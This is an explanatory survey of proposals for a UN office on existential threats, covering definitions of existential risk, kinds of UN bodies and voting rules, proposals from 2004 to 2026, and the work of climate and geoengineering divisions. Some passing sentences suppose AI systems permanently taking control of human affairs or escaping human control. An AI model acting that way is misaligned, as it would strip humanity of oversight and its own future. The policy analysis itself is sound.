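# Proposals for a United Nations office on existential threats from climate change, AI and biotechnology

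## What counts as an existential threat, and what bodies the UN can create

A United Nations office on existential threats would be a single permanent UN body that monitors several dangers to human survival and, in the more ambitious versions, helps to control them. Scholars and campaigners have proposed versions of the idea for about two decades. One version would have separate divisions for climate change, artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, and would sit under the Security Council or elsewhere in the UN. No published proposal appears to have exactly these three divisions, but some describe a general office. For example, the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) includes a "UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction" among its ideas.

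All 193 member states sit in the UN General Assembly, with one vote each. The Security Council has fifteen members and is mainly responsible for international peace and security. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a substantive decision. The Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Secretariat is the UN's staff, under the Secretary-General. A combined office's abilities would depend first on what its founders meant by "existential", and then on which of these bodies set it up.

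### What makes a threat existential

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could either wipe out Earth's intelligent life prematurely or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" for a good future. Only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk is extinction. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had, reaches it in a form flawed beyond repair, or reaches it with good prospects and then loses them for good. A disaster that left some people alive but unable ever to rebuild society would therefore count. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction alone would make a poor definition, because humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down,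 and the catastrophe lies in dying out early.

Global catastrophic risk, the wider term, means a risk of very great harm across the world from which humanity might still recover. Bostrom's earlier scheme in *Existential Risks* also used recovery as the dividing line, separating "endurable" disasters from "terminal" ones. The lower boundary is much less clear, and the review *Extinction of the human species* concedes that global catastrophic risk has no single crisp definition. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) proposed a threshold of losing 25% of the world's population, roughly two billion people today, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They called the risk of a 10% loss "global decimation risk" and admitted that both thresholds are partly arbitrary. There is also no agreement on how the two main terms relate. According to *The existential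 risk space of climate change*, existential risk can be either a subset of global catastrophic risk or a synonym for it.

Anyone drafting a mandate would probably look for a legal text to copy, such as the United States' Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act ordered the federal assessment that Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote at the research organisation RAND. The political scientist Roger Pielke reproduces the Act's definitions (Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*). Existential risk means only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Global catastrophic risk covers events consequential enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale. The Act therefore defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, and global catastrophic risk more loosely than Kemp and colleagues do. The narrower definition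 of existential risk makes a large difference for AI. If AI systems permanently took control of human affairs and ruined humanity's prospects without killing anyone, Bostrom's definition would cover the case but the Act's would not.

The choice of definition matters most clearly for climate change. In a table of risks by scope and severity, the Global Priorities Project classed global warming of 6°C as "catastrophic" and an asteroid that wipes out humanity as "fatal". It judged the most likely levels of warming very unlikely to cause extinction, but saw an existential danger in the small chance of extreme warming. Research had suggested that 11 to 12°C would make most of the planet uninhabitable, and around 7°C or more could conceivably produce conflict on an existential scale. The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, cited in the same report, estimated a chance of about 10% that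 warming would eventually reach 6°C, and about 3% that it would reach 10°C, if emissions followed a medium-high path. Those figures are old and highly uncertain, and the world may not follow that emissions path.

Kemp and colleagues call warming of 3°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 "extreme climate change", and it falls within the range of 2.1 to 3.9°C that they gave in 2022 for the trajectory at the time. An office whose mandate copied the American definition of existential risk could not work on such warming unless somebody could show how it could lead to extinction. Under Bostrom's definition, its staff would have to argue that the damage was permanent. The case would be much easier to make under the American definition of global catastrophic risk, since 3°C could plausibly set civilisation back without ending it, but it would be hard again under the 25% threshold.

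A strict mandate would thus produce an odd climate division. It would study runaway feedbacks, such as methane from thawing permafrost, and the possibility that the climate is more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the best estimate. It would also watch solar geoengineering, the reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth, because stopping it suddenly could cause very rapid warming. Other bodies would remain responsible for cutting emissions. A catastrophic-risk mandate would take in most of climate policy, along with all the bodies that already work on it. Kemp and colleagues argue against so neat a line, because climate change could help to trigger a war or weaken humanity's ability to recover from one, and moderate warming would then add indirectly to the risk of extinction. This is a good argument, but accepting it would make a narrow mandate much less limiting, since poverty and bad government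 also add to the risk indirectly.

The same distinction applies to biotechnology. The Global Priorities Project considers natural pandemics very unlikely to kill off humanity, partly because a highly lethal germ tends to kill its hosts before it can spread. Engineered germs might be both highly lethal and able to spread widely. A division for existential risk in the strict sense would cover engineered germs but not most outbreaks.

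Officials use "existential threat" far more loosely than scholars do. In September 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres named three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026). He returned to the list in his farewell speech to the Assembly six days later, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026). Inequality on its own fits neither of the scholarly definitions, and the list omits biotechnology, so an office based on it would cover inequality but not engineered disease.

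A definition must also specify whose existence is at stake. Rafizadeh's opinion article *Addressing Guterres’ triad of ‘existential threats’* mentions the existential risks that small island states face from rising seas. The scholarly definitions miss this case because a country can disappear while humanity survives. Island governments would vote in the Assembly on any mandate, and they could reasonably object to a definition that left them out.

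### The kinds of body on offer

The word "office" is also vague. The United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, allows for bodies that differ widely in their powers and in who oversees them. The table gives a real example of each kind. "Assessed contributions" are compulsory payments by member states on an agreed scale.

| Kind of body | Example | Who appoints the head | Who pays | Can it bind states? |
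|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat office | UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | The Secretary-General | All UN members through the regular budget, plus gifts | No |
| Subsidiary organ of the Assembly | UN Environment Programme | The Assembly, on the Secretary-General's nomination | Mostly voluntary donors, with a small share from the regular budget | No |
| Subsidiary organ of the Council | UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), for Iraq, 1999 to 2007 | The Secretary-General, with the Council's approval | Iraq, out of its oil revenue | Only with the Council's authority behind it |
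| Specialized agency | World Health Organization (WHO) | Its member states, on the nomination of its executive board | Its members through assessed contributions, plus larger voluntary gifts | In part: its health regulations bind members that do not opt out |
| Treaty organisation | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | The states that have joined the treaty | Those same states, mainly through assessed contributions | The treaty binds the states that have joined |
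| Expert panel | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | The panel elects its own co-chairs; the Assembly appoints the members | The UN, from existing resources, plus gifts | No |

A Secretariat office has the least formal power of these bodies, but it has two advantages. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter bars its staff from taking instructions from any government. Article 99 allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that in his opinion may threaten international peace, so an alarming finding could reach the Council directly through him.

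A subsidiary organ is a body that the Council or the Assembly creates by resolution and can abolish in the same way. Its powers depend on which of the two created it. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets the Council order sanctions or authorise force once it has found a threat to the peace. UNMOVIC could demand entry to Iraqi sites because the Council had ordered Iraq to open them. The Assembly cannot give its organs comparable powers, because it can only discuss and recommend on matters outside the UN's own running. Its main power over governments is financial, since Article 17 requires members to pay the share of UN expenses that it assigns them.

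Specialized agencies have their own treaties, members and budgets, and a formal agreement ties each to the UN. Article 57 of the UN Charter describes their work as economic, social, cultural, educational, health "and related fields". A climate or public health body would easily fit that description, but one that polices dangerous technology would fit less well. The OPCW, which checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones, is a separate treaty organisation, not a specialized agency.

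An expert panel's only authority comes from its findings. The General Assembly created the AI panel in 2025, and its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Security Council in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Many stronger bodies lack that kind of access, but the Council was not obliged to act on the briefing.

### Who can create one, and by what vote

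The easiest way to create a UN body is for the Secretary-General to set it up without a vote. The Secretary-General is the UN's chief administrative officer under Article 97 of the United Nations Charter and appoints its staff under Article 101, within regulations set by the General Assembly. Guterres set up a high-level advisory body on AI on his own authority. But the Assembly approves the budget, which requires a two-thirds majority under Article 18, so a unit created this way has to rely on existing funds or donations. When Ban Ki-moon wanted to turn the UN's disarmament department into an office in 2007, he took the plan to the Assembly first.

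Under Article 22, the General Assembly can create whatever subsidiary organs it considers necessary for its functions. Most decisions need a simple majority of members present and voting, which is 97 if all 193 vote. "Important questions" need two thirds, or 129 if all vote, and Article 18 says these include recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security. The number needed is usually lower because the Assembly's rules don't count abstentions as votes. Proposers have some influence over which threshold applies. An office for scientific advice might pass by a simple majority, though its budget would need two thirds, while an office presented as protecting international peace is more likely to need two thirds from the start. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Security Council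 is handling, unless the Council asks for them.

Article 29 gives the Council the equivalent power. Under Article 27, the Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to decide procedural matters, and nine votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members" to decide anything else. In practice, a permanent member can block a resolution only by voting against it, not by abstaining.

The voting threshold for creating a new organ is not obvious. Article 29 appears under the heading "Procedure", so any nine members could arguably create an office over a permanent member's objection. The Council has acted on that argument at least once. In September 1959 it set up a subcommittee to look into fighting in Laos, although the Soviet Union voted against it, because the Council's president ruled the question procedural. The Soviet delegate called the ruling illegal. That subcommittee could only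 gather information, and a body that makes demands on states would be unlikely to count as procedural. Anyone planning such a body under the Council should assume that each of the five permanent members can block it.

A new treaty avoids the veto. States negotiate it, and it comes into force when enough of them have ratified it; the chemical weapons treaty needed 65. Under Article 59, the UN starts such negotiations, where appropriate, when the world needs a new specialized agency. To be linked to the UN, the agency needs an agreement with the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 states that decides by simple majority, and the Assembly must approve that agreement (Article 63). A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an AI body could be severely weakened if the few countries with the most capable systems stayed out.

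Amending the Charter is the hardest option. Article 108 requires the votes of two thirds of all General Assembly members (129 of 193, regardless of attendance), then ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Under Article 109, two thirds of the Assembly and any nine Security Council members can call a general conference to review the Charter. Permanent members cannot veto the call, but the conference's recommendations need the same ratification. Amendments have come into force only in 1965, 1968 and 1973, and all concerned the size of the Security Council or the Economic and Social Council, or the number of votes needed for a decision. A combined office would need an amendment only if its founders wanted it to be a seventh principal organ, alongside the six in Article 7, or to have powers that no existing organ has.

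### What a combined office might do

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes a survey by Maas and Villalobos that sorted 47 proposals for AI institutions by task, under seven headings that include joint research, emergency response and the sharing of benefits. Most of the rest can be reduced to four functions, which also apply to climate and biotechnology.

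Assessing a risk means working out how large it is and how it is changing, then telling governments. An expert panel can do this without power over anyone.

Coordinating means getting existing bodies to share information and close the gaps between them. Under Articles 58 and 63, the UN may consult the specialized agencies and make recommendations to them, but it cannot give them orders. A combined office with this function could ask the WHO to change its plans for engineered pandemics, but the WHO could decline.

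Setting rules can mean anything from issuing voluntary guidelines to making binding law. Whether a rule is binding depends more on its source than its wording. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, treaties bind their parties, and Security Council decisions bind every UN member.

Most proposals combine inspection and enforcement, although different bodies usually carry them out. Inspection is a form of verification, which means checking through visits, measurements or records that a party is doing what it promised. Enforcement imposes consequences for a breach. The OPCW can send inspectors into a chemical plant and suspend a member's rights, but it cannot impose sanctions that all states must apply. The Security Council can do so under Article 41 of the UN Charter, unless a permanent member vetoes the decision.

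## Proposals for a UN office on existential threats, 2004 to 2026

Proposals for a UN body on existential threats range from a small team inside the Secretariat to a rebuilt Security Council with its own risk analysts. Most of the bodies that would cover every threat could only study and advise, while those with inspectors or enforcement powers would generally deal with a single threat. An office with divisions for climate, AI and biotechnology would need both broad coverage and powers of inspection or enforcement to control these dangers as well as monitor them. Only one proposal clearly offers both, and it is the least likely to be adopted.

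### Separate agencies and treaties

The American judge Richard Posner proposed several new bodies in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), an early book on dangers of this kind. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner considered a long list of risks and kept four: asteroid impacts, a particle accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. He dropped natural pandemics because he considered them too small to count, and superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades of scientific work away, so an office based on his list would have had no AI division.

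Posner wanted separate agencies for the environment and for biological weapons. The first would be an international version of the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to St. Cyr's (2006) review of *Catastrophe*, it would enforce environmental treaties and probably have ties to the UN. The second would be a security agency inside the WHO. Posner suggested Interpol as an alternative because the WHO has no tradition of policing. Presumably, the environmental agency would need its own treaty and the weapons agency would need the consent of its host organisation.

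The only body in Posner's book that would deal with catastrophic risks in general is a centre where experts from different fields would assess them and plan responses. Posner also wanted the US Congress to have new projects reviewed for catastrophic risk. Quirk (2006) dismissed all the suggestions as "a scattergun approach". St. Cyr liked the proposed environmental agency but asked how it would affect the WHO, the International Atomic Energy Agency and other UN bodies that already handle risks in their own fields.

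Parson's criticism matters more for a combined office. He agreed that all four risks deserved more attention, but found that the case for each rested on arguments specific to it. Posner's common method, weighing the costs of action against its benefits, did not work well across the four. The head of a combined office would need such a method to divide one budget among very different threats.

The historian Michael Bess also prefers separate arrangements, in his case because he thinks the UN is too weak. His book *Planet in Peril* covers climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. In *Constructive Moves on the International Front for the Next 25 Years*, Bess (2022) proposes to rely on treaties and diplomacy. He wants one treaty, verified by inspections, to restrict biological weapons and synthetic biology (the design and construction of living things). A second would cover AI and cyberwarfare,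 and a third would restrain the arms race in the oceans and outer space.

Bess also proposes that the United States create an Office for Emerging Biotechnology and encourage other countries to copy it, until the national offices form a worldwide network of regulators. A single government could start without a UN vote, but the network would have no authority over laboratories in countries that stayed out.

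Bess proposes what he calls moderate reforms to the UN itself in this period: a larger Security Council, limits on the veto and new peacebuilding work for the General Assembly. Calling them moderate seems optimistic, because enlarging the Council or legally restricting the veto requires amending the Charter. He leaves much stronger institutions until the second half of the century. *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch* describes an elected World Parliament, a more representative Security Council and a standing UN army. Bess thinks the world will need such bodies to regulate the editing of human genes and extreme forms of climate engineering.

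### Offices and panels that cover every threat

The Global Priorities Project proposed a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction with a much smaller role. The project's researchers gathered more than 100 ideas at workshops in Oxford and Helsinki, with money from Finland's foreign ministry, and recommended three. The office was one of five ways to carry out the third recommendation, which was to build international attention to existential risk.

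The office would cover existential risk in general, which for the project includes nuclear war, extreme climate change, engineered pandemics, AI, global totalitarianism and natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Its staff would support research, pass the results to the parts of the UN that deal with states engaged in risky activities, and raise the alarm if a new danger appeared suddenly. They would have no power to make rules or carry out inspections.

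The office would start as a team inside an existing body. The project suggested either the UN's disaster risk reduction office, then called UNISDR, or OCHA, which coordinates humanitarian aid. Both have useful skills but tend to concentrate on frequent disasters. The team could become a separate office once it could stand alone or once the risks had grown. This is probably the easiest route in any of the proposals, because the Secretary-General could assign a few people to the subject without a vote. Alternatively, he could appoint a high-level panel.

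The project warned that a weak office might make things worse if other agencies concluded that existential risk was no longer their problem, and that agencies would probably quarrel over who was responsible for what. The office would also need steady funding, would have to assure existing bodies that it would not take theirs, and might need a member state to champion it. In 2023 one of the suggested hosts, the disaster office now called UNDRR, published a study that found the UN system poorly prepared for global catastrophic risk, according to Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to ‘Human Proof’*.

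The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, proposed a similar body in April 2021 but gave it an explicit list of subjects. The Millennium Project's *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021) names ten threats to human survival:

- a lone individual using a weapon of mass destruction, most likely one made with synthetic biology
- loss of control over future forms of AI
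- the spread of nuclear weapons and escalation to nuclear war
- uncontrollable pandemics
- catastrophic global warming
- an asteroid collision
- a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field
- gamma ray bursts
- malicious nanotechnology, such as tiny machines that copy themselves without limit
- an accident in a particle accelerator

Four of the ten threats would fit into divisions for climate, AI and biotechnology. The Project left out shortages of fresh water, the concentration of wealth and ethnic violence because it judged that they do not threaten humanity with extinction.

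The ten threats differ widely in likelihood, and the Project does not rank them. Parson's review gives some idea of the range. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, big enough to kill most or all people, hits the Earth an estimated once every 50 to 100 million years. The feared accelerator accident would begin with a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that turns ordinary matter into more of itself. One team of physicists put the chance of this at no more than 1 in 500 million a year and another at no more than 1 in 500,000, and later work strengthened the case that it is impossible. Warming, by contrast, is already happening. An office with a small staff would have to neglect most of the ten threats, and it would need an agreed reason for choosing which ones to work on.

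In June 2021 the Millennium Project sent Guterres an open letter, *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021), with 200 signatories according to its headline. The letter asked him to support a General Assembly resolution in September that would direct the Secretariat to study whether such an office was feasible. In the memo attached to the letter, the office would coordinate efforts to prevent the threats, but the letter itself proposed the smaller job of coordinating research on them. Agencies such as the WHO would have much less reason to object to an office that only coordinated research. A government would still have had to put the resolution on the Assembly's agenda, and the Assembly does not appear to have adopted one.

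The Global Challenges Foundation's *World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks* (2018), an idea from an open submission, sounds more ambitious. It proposes an agency that would "analyse, research, monitor and manage" existential risks and the new technologies related to them. The agency could be either a new intergovernmental organisation or a UN body. This choice would greatly affect its power to manage risks, because a treaty creating an organisation could bind its members, while a General Assembly resolution creating a UN body could not.

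The other common idea is a panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Adam Day, of the UN University's Centre for Policy Research, repeatedly heard calls for "an IPCC for existential risks" during two years of consultations. He lists several versions, including the International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks that Daniel Bressler and Jeff Alstott proposed in 2023.

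Bressler and Alstott gave an unusually detailed design for a panel that would cover only risks that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation worldwide. One working group would report on particular risks, and another on subjects that concern all of them, such as forecasting and international cooperation. Teams of volunteer experts would write the reports in five-year cycles, with five to ten full-time staff in each working group. The suggested teams would cover climate change, AI and biosecurity, as well as nuclear weapons, asteroids and volcanoes. They are the closest thing in these proposals to the three divisions, although they would only write reports.

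Each participating country would have one delegate. The panel could start on a topic only if 90% of the delegates who voted approved it, and the same share would have to endorse every line of the summaries for policymakers. No single country would have a veto, but if all 193 UN members joined and voted, 20 of them could keep a topic off the agenda or strike a sentence from a summary. A major power could probably find 19 allies on a subject it cared about. The reports would include policy recommendations, which governments could ignore. A General Assembly resolution would create the panel as a subsidiary organ. Its designers expected it to be cheap, citing the IPCC, which was spending about $4.5 million a year at the time.

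### New councils

Two writers wanted to change the UN's decision-making councils, but they disagreed completely about the veto. Popovski (2020), in *Towards Multiple Security Councils*, proposed adding a Peacebuilding Council, a Climate Security Council and a Health Security Council, in which no member would have a veto. The existing Security Council would keep its Chapter VII powers. Popovski wrote the paper for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, in June 2020, when the Security Council had still not agreed on a resolution about COVID-19.

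The five permanent members would have permanent seats on all three new councils, and other countries could join them. Popovski suggested Japan, partly because it might then stop asking for a permanent seat on the Security Council. The new councils would take on tasks that the Security Council referred to them, but could also act on their own initiative when it was silent. They could start at different times. Popovski thought the Peacebuilding Council would be the easiest to set up, because it could grow out of the existing Peacebuilding Commission, and that the health council was the most urgent.

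Popovski's climate council would bring in mayors, businesses and indigenous groups as well as governments. It might also work as a "climate club", giving privileges only to countries that agreed to a minimum carbon price. The Health Security Council would work with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, and would lead the analysis of future crises, a job he considered the WHO too weak to do. The plan does not cover AI, though he mentioned a Cybersecurity Council as a later possibility.

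The General Assembly would set up the councils as subsidiary organs under Article 22 and approve their budgets, without changing the Charter. Popovski expected the permanent members to eventually accept the councils. He notes that four of the five at first opposed enlarging the Security Council in the early 1960s, but ratified the change after the Assembly had voted for it.

These would be security councils mainly in name. Like any organ of the Assembly, they could not give orders to states, so the permanent members would lose little by giving up a veto there. This lack of authority makes the councils easier to create but less useful. The climate club could be an exception because its members would take on real obligations, but they would do so by agreement, so the club would in effect be a treaty.

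Vladimir Rogozhin's *United Humanity*, apparently written in about 2017, proposes making existential risk the central concern of the UN Security Council. The paper would rename the council the Council of Existential Security and enlarge it to 25 members, each with a veto, which Rogozhin regards as a "school" for reaching consensus. The current permanent members would keep their vetoes without conditions. A veto by any of the other twenty would count only if more than half of the UN's registered supporters worldwide backed it in an online vote.

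The renamed council would have a World Center for the Analysis of Existential Risks, which would monitor threats, write annual reports and draft a research programme for the council to approve. A second centre would deal with the consequences of natural and industrial disasters. The council could also impose sanctions and deploy permanent UN peacekeeping and counter-terrorism forces. This plan is the only one of these proposals that clearly puts the people who assess every kind of threat under a body that can act on their findings by force. Members would pay for the UN through an "Earth Tax", at rates based on the size of their economies, their pollution, their military spending and their arms trade.

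The plan has serious practical problems. New members could not belong to military alliances or host foreign bases, and they would have to be parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But Rogozhin's list of candidates includes Canada, Germany, Italy and Turkey, which belong to NATO, and India and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty. Up to 25 vetoes would make it easier to block action than the current five do. The changes would also require amendments to the Charter. Rogozhin scheduled the first enlargement for 2020 and 2021, but it did not happen. The same programme would move the UN's headquarters to Iceland and make Esperanto an official language.

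### What governments did with *Our Common Agenda*

Governments have not voted on any of these plans, but they have considered related ideas from Secretary-General Guterres. In September 2021, three months after the Millennium Project's letter, he presented *Our Common Agenda*, a report on the future of the UN that member states had requested on the organisation's 75th anniversary. One of his outside advisers was Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk.

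The report discusses "extreme, global catastrophic or even existential risks", such as a biological attack, a cyberattack on vital infrastructure, a nuclear event, a fast-moving environmental disaster and technology that is not effectively regulated. Guterres proposed dividing the work among four smaller instruments rather than creating an office: a Futures Lab, an envoy for future generations, an Emergency Platform and a regular report on global risks. He also suggested that the Trusteeship Council, a principal organ with no territories left to supervise, could speak for future generations.

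Guterres proposed holding a Summit of the Future in 2023 to discuss many of these ideas. It took place a year late, in September 2024, when the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future together with a Declaration on Future Generations and a Global Digital Compact. Russia tried at the last moment to add an amendment against interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. Governments acknowledge "rising catastrophic and existential risks" near the beginning of the Pact, but what they agreed to do about Guterres's four instruments was much less bold.

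**The Futures Lab** was the easiest proposal to carry out. Guterres intended it to assess the future effects of major policies and to report on long-term trends and catastrophic risks. He had formed a UN Futures Lab network before the summit, as Day notes, and did not need the Pact to create it. The network helps UN staff and governments with foresight, the systematic study of possible futures. It does not supervise anything, and existential risk is only a small part of what it covers.

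The UN also published its first global risk report in 2025, and Guterres planned one every five years. The report draws on a survey that asked officials, business people and experts how important they thought various risks were and how well prepared the world was. The survey is useful for finding out what worries governments, but it is a poor way to assess a danger with no precedent. Day points out that people judge risks by their own experience, and nobody has experienced an engineered pandemic that threatens the species or the loss of control over AI. The report does not replace an expert panel like the one Bressler and Alstott designed.

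**The envoy for future generations** has made less progress. The envoy would speak at the UN for people born over the coming century. In the declaration attached to the Pact, governments only took note of Guterres's proposal, and he does not appear to have appointed anyone. A 2013 report from the Secretary-General's office had considered an earlier version of the post, a High Commissioner for Future Generations, but by 2017 the Global Priorities Project described attempts to create one as stalled. The project also doubted how useful such posts are for existential risk, since the holder might spend the time on pollution or cultural heritage. The declaration does provide for a high-level meeting on future generations during the Assembly session that opens in 2028.

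**The Emergency Platform** was the closest of the four to a body with power, and governments cut it back the most. In a large enough crisis of any cause, the Secretary-General would have convened governments, UN agencies and other organisations to agree on a response, without creating a permanent organisation. The plan would therefore have covered an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster, but only after it happened. Even before the summit, Day described the plan as feasible but contentious. In the Pact, governments did not set up the platform but asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to "complex global shocks", within his existing authority and in consultation with them.

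The two instruments that survived both produce information. Governments did not commit to the other two, which would have created a permanent voice for future people and an agreed procedure for taking charge in a crisis. Before the summit, Day thought it unlikely that states that could not agree on the Emergency Platform would repurpose the Trusteeship Council or set up a world government, and the outcome supports him. Governments did agree in the Global Digital Compact to create the scientific panel on AI, but it covers only that subject.

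### Assembling a three-division office

No published plan appears to have exactly these divisions for climate, AI and biotechnology, so the three-division office is a model assembled from the proposals above. Bressler and Alstott's panel is a guide to what the divisions might study, and the Global Priorities Project suggests how the office could begin. Rogozhin offers an example of such a body under the Security Council. Inspections and enforcement would have to come from something like Bess's biological treaty or Posner's agencies.

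These parts are hard to combine because they depend on different legal powers. For instance, inspectors under a biological weapons treaty would answer to the states that had joined it, not to a UN official who coordinates research. The table compares the proposals by the four functions of a combined office. "Unclear" means the published description can be read in more than one way.

| Proposal | Place in the UN | Assess | Coordinate | Set rules | Inspect or enforce |
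|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner's agencies and risk centre (2004) | Environmental agency tied to the UN; weapons agency in the WHO or Interpol; separate centre | Yes, in the centre | Unclear | No; treaties would supply the environmental rules | Yes, in the two agencies |
| UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction (2017) | Team in an existing body, later its own office | Yes, by supporting research | Yes | No | No |
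| Council of Existential Security (about 2017) | Replaces the Security Council | Yes, in its risk centre | Yes | Yes, binding on all members | Yes, with sanctions and UN forces |
| World Agency for Advanced Technologies and Existential Risks (2018) | New organisation or UN body | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Climate, Health and Peacebuilding Councils (2020) | Subsidiary organs of the Assembly | Yes | Yes | Recommendations, plus a carbon price for club members | No, apart from privileges for club members |
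| Office of Strategic Threats (2021) | UN office, after a feasibility study | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *Our Common Agenda* instruments (2021) | Mostly the Secretariat | Yes, in the Futures Lab and risk report | Yes, through the Emergency Platform | No | No |
| Treaties and national biotechnology offices (2022) | Mostly outside the UN | Unclear | Yes, through the network of national offices | Yes, for states that join and through national regulators | Yes, inspections under the biological treaty |
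| International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (2023) | Subsidiary organ of the Assembly | Yes | No | Recommendations only | No |

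## What divisions for climate, AI and biotechnology would have to do

Few of these proposals describe the daily work of each division. That work would differ greatly, mainly because different people hold the information each division would need. Governments already report their greenhouse gas emissions, and anyone with the right instruments can measure warming. A few companies hold most of the information an AI division would need. A biotechnology division would need evidence from DNA manufacturers, laboratories and hospitals worldwide, most of which have no duty to tell the UN anything.

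### Climate: emissions and extreme warming

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but China, the United States, India, the European Union and Russia together emit more than half of the world's carbon dioxide. The harm builds up over decades because much of the gas stays in the air for centuries and warming depends on the total emitted so far. A climate division would have years to check its figures, but by the time it was certain of a danger, much of the damage would be irreversible.

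Under the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty of 2015, most governments must report their emissions every two years. They mostly calculate the figures instead of measuring them, for example by multiplying the tonnes of coal burned in power stations by a standard amount of carbon dioxide per tonne. The UN climate secretariat in Bonn organises teams of experts to review the reports. Reviewers can point out missing data or a faulty method, but they may not judge whether a country's target is good enough. Article 13 of the treaty requires the system to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". The United States left the agreement in January 2026.

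Air measurements provide an independent check, but they work better for some gases than others. In 2018 scientists noticed that the level of CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer, was falling too slowly for production to have stopped. Researchers traced much of the new pollution to eastern China without inspecting any factories. This was possible because CFC-11 has no natural source. Forests, soils and oceans take in and release huge amounts of carbon dioxide, so it is much harder to work out one country's share from the air.

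A climate division that pressed governments for deeper emissions cuts would face the same disagreements that already hold up the climate talks. The 2026 UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November without agreement on its main decision. The European Union, the Marshall Islands and others objected to a draft that did not mention fossil fuels, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026).

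The climate division would have more to add on extreme warming. Its staff could watch the ice sheets for early signs of it and study how a much hotter climate would affect food supplies. The IPCC already assesses the research on most of this, so the division would need to concentrate on the worst cases and on what governments should do about them.

### Climate: solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the climate division's subject that most resembles a traditional security problem, because one government could begin it alone. In the best-known method, aircraft would cool the planet by releasing reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. Mount Pinatubo put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere in 1991 and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or two. Deliberate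 cooling would begin within months, and it could change rainfall in countries that had no say in the decision. If the programme stopped suddenly after offsetting a lot of warming, most of that warming would probably return within a decade or two.

Nobody has yet tried to block sunlight on a scale that would cool the planet. Mathur (2026) reports in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern* that the American start-up Make Sunsets has released sulphur dioxide from balloons and sold "cooling credits". By its own account, the company had released about a tenth of a tonne, while Mount Pinatubo's eruption released around 150 million times as much.

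Satellites that track volcanic haze would almost certainly pick up a programme large enough to cool the planet. A small trial would be much easier to miss, and satellite images might not reveal who was responsible. Mathur reports that the European Union has opened a €35 million tender for research on both problems. Blame for any harm would be even harder to establish. If the monsoon failed the year after a deployment, scientists could not quickly tell the affected country whether the deployment was the cause, because monsoons sometimes fail anyway.

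No international body has clear authority over geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to avoid geoengineering that might harm biodiversity, but their decision is not binding and the United States has never joined the convention. Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to examine the subject in 2019 and 2024, but withdrew the proposal both times because countries could not agree. According to research described by the University of Amsterdam, international law already weighs against using geoengineering, on grounds of precaution. A government that used it anyway would face no inspections or automatic penalties.

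Experts also disagree about how dangerous solar geoengineering would be. David Keith of the University of Chicago told a New York panel in September 2026 that decades of research had found no "showstopper" risks, according to *Solar geoengineering has no 'showstopper' risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026). He was talking about relatively small amounts, balanced between the hemispheres, and he acknowledged legitimate concerns about governance. That month, the UN Environment Programme judged that the evidence does not support the technology as a viable response to climate change, partly because of major gaps in knowledge. Keith thinks the main need is a trusted assessment of the existing science, which a climate division could provide without any power over governments. Even an assessment might be unwelcome to campaigners for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, who oppose any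 exploration of such technologies as a climate policy.

A good assessment might still have little influence. Two studies funded by the British research agency ARIA and led by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, explored how governments might negotiate over climate cooling. According to ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), politics, strategic competition and sovereignty tended to drive the negotiations more than the climate did, and scientific experts often got little attention. Such exercises are weak evidence of what real governments would do, but Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies are increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage.

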